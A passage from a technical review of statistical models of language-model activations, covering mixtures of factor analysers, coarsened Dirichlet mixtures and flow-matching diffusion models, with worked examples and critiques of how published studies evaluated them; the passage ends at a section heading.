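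If the components have the wrong shape, even the best-fitting mixture may have infinitely many of them. Guha and colleagues show that for Gaussian components that differ only in their means, the error in the estimated mixture shrinks at a rate of about 1/√(ln N), where N is the number of activations. Going from 10,000 activations to 100 million would reduce the error by only 29%. They obtain faster rates with Laplace components.

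Miller and Dunson instead use a "coarsened" posterior, which is the distribution over parameters given that the model produced data close to the observed data, rather than exactly the observed data. If closeness means a small relative entropy, a measure of how much two distributions differ, this amounts to raising the likelihood to the power c/(c + N), where 1/c is the expected misfit. However large N becomes, the data count as fewer than c points. In the example with two skewed groups, the coarsened posterior concentrates on two components. *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020) combines this approach with skewed components to sort blood cells, a task that also involves very large samples and oddly shaped clusters.

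Coarsening would make rare concepts harder to detect. To tolerate the misfit of 0.0144 in the logistic example, c would have to be about 70. A concept that appears on one token in 10,000 would then count as 0.007 of a data point. The model would not give it its own cluster, however many examples the corpus contained, unless its activations lay extremely far from the rest. The data alone cannot determine how large a departure from a Gaussian counts as a new cluster, so the researcher has to decide.

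### Language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to fit a Dirichlet process mixture to the activations of a language model. The closest work is *From Directions to Regions* (2026), which divides the residual stream into regions with a mixture of factor analysers but fixes the number of components in advance.

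## Mixtures of factor analysers for whole language-model layers

A Gaussian mixture can describe the joint density of a whole layer, but full covariance matrices require very many parameters, and diagonal ones ignore how the coordinates vary together within each component. A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) is a compromise in which each Gaussian component varies mainly along a few learned directions. *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers* (2012) credits the model to Ghahramani and Hinton (1996) and describes it as approximating curved surfaces with flat pieces. Shafran and colleagues applied it to language models in *From Directions to Regions* and were, to their knowledge, the first to do so.

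Sparse autoencoders describe an activation with single directions, but some concepts seem to need several dimensions. Activations for the days of the week, for example, tend to form a circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) call a feature irreducible if it doesn't split into lower-dimensional features that are independent or never occur together. A circle fits this definition because its two coordinates depend on each other, since one must be zero when the other is at its maximum, and both are non-zero at most points. Shafran and colleagues also build on earlier findings that language-model activations span many directions overall but vary along only a few within any small region.

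### Factor analysis

Factor analysis explains the correlations between many coordinates by a few hidden variables, called factors. It assumes that an activation vector with d coordinates arises as

x = μ + W·z + ε.

Here μ is the mean, and the R entries of z, called factors, are independent standard Gaussians. Each of the R columns of W, called loadings, is the change in x when one factor rises by 1. The noise ε is Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix Ψ, so its coordinates are independent.

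The covariance of x is the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ, which expands to

W·zzᵀ·Wᵀ + W·zεᵀ + εzᵀ·Wᵀ + εεᵀ.

The average of zzᵀ is the identity matrix, because the factors are independent and have variance 1. The two middle terms average to zero because the noise is independent of the factors, and εεᵀ averages to Ψ. This leaves

C = WWᵀ + Ψ.

All covariance between different coordinates therefore comes from the loadings.

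A mixture of two such models, each with one loading, reproduces the X-shaped density of French and code exactly. The loading is (0.949, 0.949) for French and (0.949, −0.949) for code, and the noise variance is 0.1. Each coordinate then has variance 0.949² + 0.1 = 1, and the covariance is 0.9 for French and −0.9 for code.

Principal component analysis (PCA) also finds a few important directions, but it has no separate noise term for each coordinate. If one coordinate varies widely but is unrelated to the others, PCA may devote a direction to it, while factor analysis can treat its variance as noise. Separate noise terms are useful in residual streams, where a few coordinates take extreme values.

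### Why the axes are arbitrary

Suppose we rotate the loadings among themselves by replacing W with WQ, where Q is a rotation matrix. Since QQᵀ is the identity, the covariance stays the same:

(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = W·QQᵀ·Wᵀ = WWᵀ.

The density is also the same, so no amount of data can favour one set of loadings over the other.

In two dimensions, for example, ignoring noise, the loadings (3, 0) and (0, 1) give variances of 9 and 1 and no covariance. So do the loadings (2.12, 0.71) and (−2.12, 0.71). If the first pair corresponded to a film's genre and its age, each loading in the second pair would mix the two. The data determine the subspace that the loadings span and how much the activations vary in each direction within it, but not which directions to use as axes. A researcher can fix the axes by convention, such as taking the direction of greatest variance first, but that direction may not match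 a single concept.

### Counting the parameters

Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models in the study, has a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates. A full covariance matrix at this width has about 8.4 million free entries, whereas a mean and ten loadings have 11 · 4,096 = 45,056.

| Each component has | Numbers per component | Numbers for 32,000 components |
|---|---|---|
| A mean and separate variances | 8,192 | 0.26 billion |
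| A mean and ten loadings | 45,056 | 1.4 billion |
| A mean and a full covariance | 8.4 million | 269 billion |

The 4,096 noise variances add almost nothing to the middle row, because all components share them.

The full version would also need more data. Shafran and colleagues trained on 100 million activations, or about 3,100 per component with 32,000 components. That is too few for an invertible sample covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions.

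Evaluating a Gaussian requires the inverse of its covariance, which for a factor analyser is

C⁻¹ = Ψ⁻¹ − Ψ⁻¹W·(I + WᵀΨ⁻¹W)⁻¹·WᵀΨ⁻¹.

Ψ is diagonal, so it is easy to invert, and the matrix in brackets is only 10 × 10. Computing the density of one activation under one component therefore takes roughly 50,000 multiplications instead of several million. One pass over 100 million activations with 32,000 components takes about 160 quadrillion multiplications. A GPU performing 100 trillion multiplications per second would need about half an hour, plus perhaps another hour to compute the gradients.

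### Fitting thousands of regions

The mixture has a mean μₖ and loadings Wₖ for every component k:

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ · N(x | μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ).

Sharing the noise Ψ helps to prevent collapse, because no component can shrink its own noise to fit a few identical activations.

Shafran and colleagues choose the number of components K and the rank R (the number of loadings) in advance. They then fit the mixture as follows:

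1. Run K-means on a random sample of 4 million activations. This algorithm alternates between assigning each activation to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its activations.
2. Use the K centres as the starting means, with equal weights, random loadings and noise variances of 1.
3. Adjust all the parameters by gradient descent to minimise the average of −log p(x) over batches of activations.

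The gradient contains the same responsibilities as the EM algorithm. For the mean of component k and a single activation x, the gradient of log p(x) is

rₖ(x) · Cₖ⁻¹ · (x − μₖ).

An activation therefore has little effect on components that have little responsibility for it.

K-means clusters points only by distance and ignores the shape of a cluster. On the X-shaped density, where both components have the same mean, two K-means clusters would each contain half of the French and half of the code. Gradient descent would then have to undo this split.

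The researchers compared K-means with two cheaper starting points, keeping everything else the same:

| Starting means | Steps until convergence | Final distance between means |
|---|---|---|
| K-means centres | 28,008 | 108 ± 65 |
| Random activations | 26,136 | 144 ± 106 |
| Random Gaussian vectors | 38,880 | 72 ± 10 |

They report that K-means reached the best likelihood, but do not give the values. Starting from random activations is quicker to set up and scales better to very large datasets. The final means are on average twice as far apart when training starts from random activations as when it starts from random vectors, so the starting point still affects the result after training.

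### Splitting an activation into a centroid and an offset

The fitted mixture assigns an activation to regions through its responsibilities. In 4,096 dimensions, one responsibility is usually close to 1 and the others close to 0. If one component's log density is higher than another's by just 0.01 per coordinate, the total difference is about 41, and the odds in its favour are about 10¹⁸ to 1. A responsibility near 1 identifies the region that fits best but doesn't measure how well it fits.

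Within a region, the best estimate of the factors is

ẑ = (I + WᵀΨ⁻¹W)⁻¹ · WᵀΨ⁻¹ · (x − μ),

and W·ẑ is the local offset. Suppose a region in two dimensions has one loading, (3, 1), and noise variances of 1, and an activation lies at (4, 0) relative to the mean. Then ẑ = 12/11 ≈ 1.09, and the offset is (3.27, 1.09). The remaining (0.73, −1.09) counts as noise. With noise variances of 10, ẑ would be only 0.6, because the model would attribute more of the distance to noise.

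If one component has nearly all the responsibility, the reconstruction is μₖ + Wₖẑ, the region's mean (its centroid) plus the offset. Otherwise, it is the average of these sums across components, weighted by responsibility. An autoencoder's reconstruction, in contrast, usually sums dozens of features.

### What the regions contain

Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures on activations from layers 6 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 8 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B. For each layer, they trained three mixtures, with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 components, all of rank 10. They collected the activations while the models processed text from The Pile, a large text dataset.

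Some regions are narrow, such as one in Llama that contains occurrences of the word "National". Moving activations towards its centroid makes words such as "Institute", "Museum" and "Championship" more likely to come next. Adding one loading makes sports words such as "League" and "Hockey" more likely, and adding another does the same for "Commission" and "Congress". Broad regions cover a theme, such as genres of fiction, where different loadings favour fantasy, television series and spy stories.

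To find out how common each kind is, the researchers sampled 50 components from every mixture and had OpenAI's language model GPT-5-mini label each one from 25 typical contexts. As the number of components grew, the balance in Gemma shifted towards narrow regions. Llama also gained narrow regions, but most of its regions remained broad even with 32,000 components.

GPT-5-mini also labelled both ends of each loading as semantic if the contexts there shared a meaning, or syntactic if they shared a form such as capital letters. Loadings were more often semantic in broad regions and more often syntactic in narrow ones. Semantic loadings became more common with more components.

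The labels for regions are more reliable than those for loadings. Three people and the language model agreed perfectly on 29 regions. On 58 loadings, the average Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was only 0.29 between people and 0.44 between people and the model. The loadings are also arbitrary axes, so rotating them could change which contexts lie at the extremes, and therefore the labels, without changing the density.

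Regions with nearby centroids tend to have related meanings. Shafran and colleagues started from a chosen region, moved repeatedly to its nearest neighbours, and found groups such as one for emotions, with separate regions for happiness and surprise. They also had a language model compare regions with three of their neighbours and count how many shared the same broad theme. They suggest that a group of regions, rather than a single one, represents a complex concept. However, when similar texts produce similar activations, any method that cuts the space into small pieces would produce neighbours with related meanings, so this result doesn't show that the network uses these pieces as units.

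### Reconstruction error

The researchers compared how well the mixtures and published sparse autoencoders reconstruct 10 million activations from Wikipedia text. The table gives the mean squared error per coordinate. K-means reconstructs each activation as the nearest of 32,000 centres.

| Layer | Autoencoder | MFA, 1,000 | MFA, 8,000 | MFA, 32,000 | K-means, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
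| Gemma, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

Shafran and colleagues write that the autoencoders have lower errors than the mixtures in all settings, but their figures show exceptions. The largest mixture has a slightly lower error in layer 18 of Gemma, and all three mixtures have much lower errors in layer 8 of Llama.

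The result for layer 8 of Llama probably reflects a problem with the autoencoder rather than a strength of the mixtures. Even K-means with 1,000 centres has an error of 0.007 there, less than a third of the autoencoder's. An autoencoder that can combine many features should easily beat a list of 1,000 fixed vectors. The activations may have been scaled or prepared differently from those used to train the autoencoder.

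The loadings reduce reconstruction error. K-means has errors 1.3 to 1.5 times as high as those of an MFA with the same number of regions. But a low reconstruction error doesn't show that the density is accurate. Comparing log-likelihoods on held-out activations would show whether 32,000 regions describe the distribution better than 1,000 or than a single Gaussian.

### Interpretability scores with different criteria

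The study also scores how much of an activation's reconstruction a person can interpret. For a reconstruction made of parts v₁, v₂ and so on, the score is

(total length of the interpretable parts) / (total length of all parts).

On 50 activations per method, the MFAs averaged 0.96 and the autoencoders 0.29.

These scores are hard to compare because Shafran and colleagues judged the two methods differently. For autoencoders, a language model judged whether a feature's published description, written in advance, related to the text at hand. If it did, the feature counted as interpretable. For an MFA's local offset, graduate students looked at the ten activations in the same region with the most similar offsets and the ten with the least similar. The offset counted as interpretable if the activation clearly shared a concept with the first ten but not with the others. This test is easier to pass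 because it doesn't require a description that holds for other activations.

The formula also favours methods with few parts, and an MFA reconstruction has only two. If the centroid is interpretable and nine times as long as the offset, the score is at least 0.9, whether or not the offset is interpretable. The centroid also contains what all activations in the layer share, such as coordinates that always have extreme values, and this adds to its length. An autoencoder can put that common part into its learned bias, which is not a feature and doesn't enter the score.

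### Locating variables in the network

Two further tests change the activations and observe the model's output. The first uses MIB, a benchmark for finding where a network represents a known variable. The variable is a city's continent, country or language in the RAVEL tasks, and the position of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question in the MCQA task. A method selects the parts of the activation that should carry the variable, replaces them with the values from another input, and scores well if the model's answer changes accordingly.

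Shafran and colleagues compared the MFAs with PCA, sparse autoencoders and two supervised methods. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) learns which of the layer's own coordinates to replace, and distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions to use instead of those coordinates. They also used DBM to select the relevant parts of the MFA, so the selection was supervised, although the mixture was not. The table gives accuracy in percent.

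| Model and task | PCA | Autoencoder | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
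| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The MFA beats the autoencoder in all eight rows and DBM in five. DAS beats the MFA in six rows, by a wide margin on MCQA, where PCA also beats the MFA in Llama.

The comparison with autoencoders is not quite fair, because the mixtures were trained on the benchmark's own training examples, while the autoencoders had learned from general text and so had to represent much more than cities or answer positions. Shafran and colleagues trained small mixtures for this test instead of using the 12 large ones, with 25 or 50 components for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA. They also tried two ranks for each and reported the best combination.

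When the selection in Gemma could use only centroids, the RAVEL scores hardly changed (86, 64 and 59), but MCQA fell from 80 to 39. The researchers conclude that regions carry the RAVEL variables and that the answer position requires variation within a region. However, a single factor analyser, which has one mean and one set of loadings and so no separate regions, matched the mixture on RAVEL. The continent, country and language of a city are therefore accessible either from regions or from a few global directions, and the RAVEL results give no reason to prefer a mixture.

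On MCQA, the single factor analyser scored 35.0% in Gemma and 34.8% in Llama, compared with 80.2% and 70.5% for the mixture. Shafran and colleagues take this as evidence that complex variables need local subspaces. But the single analyser had the same rank as one component of the mixture, so it had 25 directions (loadings), while the mixture's 100 components had 2,500. PCA also uses one set of directions for the whole space, and it scored 77.9% in Gemma and 74.3% in Llama. The mixture may therefore have beaten the single analyser because it had more directions, rather than because they were local. Testing a single analyser with several hundred directions would help separate the two explanations.

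### Steering towards a centroid

The other test uses the 12 large mixtures to steer the models. To promote a region's theme, Shafran and colleagues move the activation x part of the way to the region's centroid:

x′ = (1 − α)·x + α·μ.

With α = 0.3, for example, the new activation is 70% as far from the centroid as the old one. This shrinks every difference between the activation and the centroid, including differences that carry information about the text so far. Steering with an autoencoder adds a multiple of a feature's direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

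A centroid usually lies where the density is high, but the points on the path to it may not, just as a neuron whose activations have two modes rarely takes values between them.

The researchers tried about 15 steering strengths and had the models continue the words "I think that" eight times at each. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for how well they expressed the concept (c) and for fluency (f). The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, 2cf/(c + f), at the best strength. A concept rating of 0.2 with a fluency rating of 1 gives 0.33, so fluent text that barely expresses the concept scores poorly.

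The comparison covered 250 randomly chosen centroids or features per setting. It also included DiffMeans, a supervised method that steers along the difference between the average activations of texts with and without a concept. On Gemma, the MFAs' median score was roughly double that of these baselines. On Llama, it was about a third higher overall, with weaker results in layer 8. Using more components did not consistently improve the scores.

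The average scores are closer than the medians. In a preliminary test on 100 units in layer 18 of Gemma, the largest MFA averaged 0.24 and the autoencoder 0.195, with standard deviations of about 0.2. The difference of 0.045 is about one and a half standard errors, and both averages are low for a scale that goes up to 2. In the same test, adding the centroid to the activation instead of moving the activation towards it roughly halved the MFA's score, to 0.124. This suggests that a centroid is useful as a location rather than as a direction.

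Centroids gained mainly on concept ratings and lost some fluency. In Gemma, their concept ratings matched those of prompting, which asks the model for the concept, and of ReFT-r1, a supervised method that learns one direction per concept. Shafran and colleagues do not claim this for Llama. The table gives the fluency ratings.

| Model and layer | MFA, lowest to highest | Autoencoder | ReFT-r1 | Prompting |
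|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 0.84–0.87 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.01 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 0.85–0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 0.90–0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Prompting was therefore the better method overall in Gemma, since it expressed the concepts as well and wrote more fluently.

The concept ratings also depend on how the concepts were described. Each centroid's description came from texts typical of its region, while each feature's came from the texts that activate it most strongly, which can be misleading. Some of the autoencoders' low ratings may therefore be due to poor descriptions.

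*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark by other researchers, supports the use of locations. It compared ten methods, including MFA, in four models on six concepts with many members, such as animals and countries. The researchers drew random points from each method's representation of a concept, moved the activation towards them, and checked whether the output stayed on the concept and covered its variety. Subspaces with an offset from the origin, like those of an MFA, worked more reliably than single directions or subspaces through the origin. Most of this advantage came from the offset rather than the choice of directions. No method consistently outperformed prompting.

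For MFA, Appapogu and colleagues used only the component most closely associated with each concept. If a broad concept such as animals extends over several regions, one component can cover only part of it, and that part would be smaller in a mixture with more components.

### Concepts that add up

An MFA treats each activation as a point from one region, whereas an autoencoder treats it as a sum of features. The sum may fit better if a text's language, topic, tone and tense each contribute a separate part of the activation. Five independent properties with ten values each give 100,000 combinations. A mixture could need a region for each combination, while a sum needs only 50 features. The local offset reduces this problem, because ten loadings can represent some of the combinations within one region.

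Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data in *Structuring Sparsity*. They placed lines and curved shapes, such as circles and spheres, in a high-dimensional space and made each data point by adding points from a few of them. The MFA as originally published broke the shapes into pieces or collapsed them. Sparse autoencoders recovered about 53% of the variance of the individual shapes, and block-sparse featurizers, which the paper introduces, recovered 93% to 97%. A block-sparse featurizer, like a sparse autoencoder, describes an activation as a sum of a few parts, but each part is a point in a small subspace instead of a multiple of one direction.

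Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, add that the same principle greatly improves MFA on these data. The subspaces can therefore be useful even where it is wrong to assign each activation to only one of them. But the artificial data follow the assumptions of block-sparse featurizers exactly, so the test shows how MFA fails if activations are sums of this kind. It does not show that real activations are such sums, which Fel and colleagues present as a hypothesis. Their work on real activations concerns image models, where block-sparse featurizers described the activations more compactly than autoencoders did.

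### Activations far from the training data

Responsibilities always add up to 1, so an MFA assigns every activation to some region, even one unlike anything in the training data. For example, if a one-dimensional mixture has two equally weighted components with means of 0 and 10 and standard deviations of 1, an activation of 100 belongs to the second component with a probability that differs from 1 by about e⁻⁹⁵⁰. Yet the activation is 90 standard deviations from that component's mean, and its log density under the mixture is about −4,052, compared with −1.6 at the mean.

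A researcher who looks only at responsibilities would therefore miss the problem, which is visible in the density. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that the nearest region may fit an unfamiliar activation badly and produce a large reconstruction error. They add that more components improve coverage of the training distribution but can't guarantee low errors outside it. Their reconstruction test hardly examines this case, because The Pile includes Wikipedia.

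### The choice of rank

All regions in a mixture have the same rank. If a region varies along fewer than ten directions, the surplus loadings may fit noise. If it varies along more, the model treats the remaining variation as independent noise in each coordinate, or uses several components for what could be one region. Shafran and colleagues chose a uniform rank for simplicity and attribute the mixtures' higher reconstruction errors to this choice.

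Results from image models suggest that the right number of dimensions varies. Fel and colleagues gave every block 16 dimensions and measured how many each one used by its stable rank, the total variance divided by the variance in the direction where it is largest. Variances of 4, 2, 1 and 1, for instance, give a stable rank of 8/4 = 2. The blocks' stable ranks seldom exceeded 4. Language may need more dimensions than vision, and stable rank gives little weight to directions with small variances, so this doesn't show that ten is too many for an MFA. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) proposes blocks of different sizes, and an MFA could similarly use a different rank for each region.

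### Do the regions belong to the network?

The researcher chooses the number of regions, and there may be no correct number. Suppose a concept's activations form a circle, as those for days of the week roughly do, and the circle has radius 1. An MFA with one loading per component covers it with short straight pieces. With eight equal pieces, the circle is at most 1 − cos(π/8) ≈ 0.076 from the straight line joining a piece's ends. With 16, the maximum gap is 0.019. Adding pieces keeps improving the fit until noise or lack of data hides the difference. The boundaries between pieces are therefore a product of the fitted model, even though the circle itself is present in the network.

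The reconstruction errors look like those of such a space. Shafran and colleagues see diminishing returns beyond 8,000 components, but their step up to 8,000 multiplied the number of components by eight, and the next step only by four. In layer 6 of Gemma, the error fell by 6.5% per doubling in the first step and 5.5% in the second, and in layer 22 of Llama by 7.3% and 6.1%. Only layer 18 of Gemma shows a clear slowdown, from 4.8% to 2.2%. If these layers consisted of a few thousand separate clusters, the error should level off once the mixture covered them. The shift towards narrow regions as K grows also suggests that larger mixtures subdivide the same space more finely.

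*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* reports that block-sparse featurizers also cover curved shapes with several pieces, even though each block has enough dimensions to hold a whole curve. Diffusion models of activations do not need regions, but they also give researchers no list of parts to name.

Some of what the mixtures found must nevertheless come from the networks, because Gemma and Llama produced different proportions of narrow and broad regions with the same K, rank and corpus. To find out which regions are stable, one could train two mixtures from different K-means starts and check which regions in one have a close match in the other, as Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues did for neurons in separately trained networks. Repeating this with a different K would show which regions persist and which split. Steering requires neither kind of stability, since a centroid can be a useful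 target wherever its region's boundaries fall.

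## A diffusion model trained on a billion activations

A diffusion model learns the joint density of activations by learning to turn random noise into realistic activations. This does not require choosing a number of regions and a rank before training, as a mixture of factor analysers does. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained such models on the residual streams of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B and called them Generative Latent Priors (GLPs).

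### Flow matching

The training method, flow matching, draws a straight line from each activation to a random noise vector and teaches a network to follow such lines. One training step works as follows:

1. Take an activation z₀ and rescale every coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Draw a noise vector ε of independent standard Gaussians and a number t between 0 and 1.
3. Mix the two: z_t = (1 − t)·z₀ + t·ε.
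4. Give the network z_t and t, and have it predict the velocity ε − z₀, which is how fast and in which direction the mixture moves as t grows.
5. Adjust the network to reduce the squared error of the prediction, averaged over coordinates.

Many pairs of activation and noise can produce the same mixture, so the best prediction is their average velocity. Suppose an activation has a single coordinate that is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the mixture at t = 0.5 is 0.8. By Bayes' rule, the activation was 1 with probability 0.96, so its expected value is 0.92. The expected noise is (0.8 − 0.5 · 0.92)/0.5 = 0.68, and the best prediction is 0.68 − 0.92 = −0.24.

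To generate a new activation, one starts from pure noise at t = 1 and moves back to t = 0 in small steps. With û as the predicted velocity, a step from t to a smaller t′ is

z_t′ = z_t + û · (t′ − t).

The steps must be small because each prediction is an average. In the example, jumping from t = 0.5 to t = 0 turns 0.8 into 0.92, a value the coordinate never takes. Jumping from pure noise to t = 0 would send every sample to the mean of the data. Luo and colleagues saw this effect in plots of the first two principal components. With few steps, the samples covered only part of the real distribution, but with about 20 or more they looked much like real activations.

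A GLP is trained without labels and models one token at a time in one layer, so it can't represent how activations at neighbouring positions depend on each other. It places no explicit restriction on the shape of the density over a single activation vector, although the network's size and training limit what it learns in practice.

### Computing a density from the flow

A GLP outputs velocities, not density values. A related type of model, the normalising flow, does provide a density. It is an invertible network that maps each data point y to a point z, trained so that the resulting points follow a standard Gaussian. The density is then

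p(y) = N(z | 0, I) · |det J|,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to y. The determinant measures how much the map stretches space around y. If a one-dimensional map stretches data with standard deviation 0.1 to standard deviation 1, the density of the data is ten times the density at the corresponding point of the Gaussian. *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026) uses this formula to obtain exact likelihoods for "continuous thoughts", vectors in which a language model reasons instead of writing text. It does not model recorded activations.

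The velocities of a GLP also define an invertible map, which carries an activation from t = 0 to a point z₁ at t = 1. Over a short time dt, the map multiplies volumes by about 1 + tr(J_û)·dt, where J_û is the matrix of derivatives of the velocity û with respect to z and tr is its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. Adding up the logarithms of these factors gives

log p(z₀) = log N(z₁ | 0, I) + ∫₀¹ tr(J_û) dt.

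For the data with standard deviation 0.1, the integral is ln 10 ≈ 2.3. The resulting density is for the rescaled activation, so converting the log density to the original units requires subtracting the logarithm of each coordinate's standard deviation.

Calculating the trace exactly takes one derivative per coordinate, and each derivative takes about as much computation as a pass through the network. Llama-3.2-1B's activations have 2,048 coordinates, so 20 steps take the equivalent of about 41,000 passes. The diffusion model has 3.3 billion parameters, so a GPU performing 100 trillion multiplications per second would need about 1.4 seconds per activation, or 16 days for a million. A faster method draws a vector v of random signs and computes vᵀ·J_û·v. Averaged over random draws of v, this equals the trace, because vᵢvⱼ averages zero for different coordinates and equals 1 when i = j. This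 method needs only about 40 passes per activation, or some 20 minutes for a million, but adds random error. Using more steps makes the integral more accurate but increases the computation proportionally.

Luo and colleagues did not report densities. A held-out log-likelihood would allow a direct comparison between their diffusion model and a Gaussian or a mixture of factor analysers fitted to the same layer.

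### Training and the scaling law

The researchers trained each GLP on a billion activations from the middle layer of its language model, using each once. The text came from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and they left out only the special token that marks the beginning of a text. At two bytes per value, the activations of the smaller Llama would fill about 4 terabytes, so they generated them during training and discarded them after use.

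For Llama-3.2-1B, Luo and colleagues trained four GLPs with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters, the largest of which has more parameters than the model it describes. All the GLPs trained on a single A100 GPU, and the longest run took 5.6 days. The lowest loss reached with C arithmetic operations followed

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169).

The gap between the loss and its floor of 0.52 therefore halves whenever C grows by a factor of 2^(1/0.169) ≈ 60. For the largest GLP, C is about 2 × 10¹⁹ and the formula gives a loss of 0.76. Halving the remaining gap of 0.24 would take about 11 months on the same GPU. The floor is an extrapolation, since no run came close to it.

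The loss could show whether a GLP has learned more than the mean and covariance of the activations. Suppose the rescaled activations have variance λᵢ along their i-th principal direction. The best prediction that uses only the mean and covariance has an expected squared error of λᵢ/((1 − t)²λᵢ + t²) along this direction. Averaging over t and then over directions gives a loss of

(π/2) · (average of √λᵢ).

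A GLP with a loss below this baseline must have learned structure that a single Gaussian can't represent. If the coordinates were uncorrelated, all λᵢ would be 1 and the baseline would be 1.57. Correlations lower it. For example, if a tenth of the directions had a variance of 9.1 and the others 0.1, it would be 0.92. The paper does not report the baseline, although computing it requires only the covariance matrix, so it is unclear how much of the falling loss comes from structure beyond a Gaussian.

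### What the Fréchet distance measures

To check the quality of generated activations, Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 of them with 50,000 real ones using the Fréchet distance,

FD = ‖m − m′‖² + tr(C + C′ − 2·(C·C′)^(1/2)),

where m and C are the mean and covariance of the real activations, and m′ and C′ those of the generated ones. Even two sets of real activations differ by chance, and the distance between them sets a floor. For autoencoders, the comparison used reconstructions of real activations.

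| Source of activations | Fréchet distance | Multiple of the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, floor | 0.22 | 1 |
| Autoencoder | 1.99 | 9.0 |
| GLP, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.68 | 3.1 |
| GLP, 0.9 billion | 0.61 | 2.8 |
| GLP, 1.7 billion | 0.55 | 2.5 |
| GLP, 3.3 billion | 0.53 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, floor | 2.60 | 1 |
| Autoencoder | 6.91 | 2.7 |
| GLP, 3.4 billion | 5.93 | 2.3 |

Luo and colleagues describe the samples as nearly indistinguishable from real activations, but this measure can't support that claim. It contains only means and covariances. For a single coordinate, it reduces to

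(m − m′)² + (s − s′)²,

where s and s′ are the standard deviations. The neuron with equal modes at 1 and 5 is therefore at distance zero from the single Gaussian fitted to it, although one has two peaks and the other has one. The X-shaped density of French and code is likewise at distance zero from a round Gaussian.

A single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as a layer's activations would therefore score close to the floor, whatever the shape of their distribution. It would probably beat every GLP in the table, since their scores are all more than twice the floor. A high Fréchet distance shows that a model is poor, but the density can have the wrong shape even when the distance is low.

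The principal component plots have a similar weakness. They show only two of 4,096 directions, and the autoencoder's reconstructions also look much like real activations in these plots, even though their Fréchet distance is higher.

### A direct comparison with a Gaussian

*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) compares flow matching with a Gaussian on the related task of predicting how a language model's activations, averaged over an answer, vary between answers to the same prompt. The training data were 500,000 chat prompts with four answers each from Qwen3.5-9B. The flow-matching model had 353 million parameters. The Gaussian's mean came from a neural network, and its covariance came from the variation between answers.

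They scored both models by the energy score,

average of ‖X − y‖ − ½ · average of ‖X − X′‖,

where y is an observed activation and X and X′ are independent samples from the prediction. The true distribution has the lowest expected score, and any other distribution does worse, even one with the same mean and covariance. The table gives the scores divided by the square root of the number of coordinates.

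| Prompts | Gaussian | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.0669 | 0.0675 |
| WeirdChat, which elicits odd behaviour | 0.0698 | 0.0685 |
| IFEval, which tests following instructions | 0.1033 | 0.1003 |

The Gaussian did slightly better on familiar prompts and the flow on unfamiliar ones, with differences of 1% to 3%. Both overestimated how much the answers vary. These results show that a flow's flexibility can bring little benefit and that a Gaussian is a useful baseline. They may not hold for GLPs, because averages over many tokens tend to look more Gaussian than single activations.

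### Putting activations back into the model

In a second check, Luo and colleagues replaced the activations of Llama-3.1-8B with reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted 2,048 passages of text. The loss rose by 0.1976 with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions and by 0.0513 with the GLP's. On the version of Llama trained to follow instructions, the same autoencoder and GLP raised the loss by 0.2224 and 0.0860, respectively.

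This test is sensitive to any error that affects the later layers, including errors that leave the mean and covariance unchanged. But a GLP doesn't reconstruct anything by itself, so the researchers mixed each real activation with noise in equal parts and used the GLP to remove the noise in 20 steps. The result depends heavily on the real activation. Along a direction with variance 9 after rescaling, the noisy mixture has a correlation of 0.95 with the original, and along a direction with variance 1, the correlation is 0.71. The GLP has to restore missing detail, which is much easier than generating an activation from pure noise.

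The comparison is also uneven because an autoencoder has to rebuild the activation from a small set of active features, whereas the GLP receives a noisy version of all 4,096 coordinates. A fairer baseline would remove the same noise using only the activations' mean and covariance.

### Moving steered activations back

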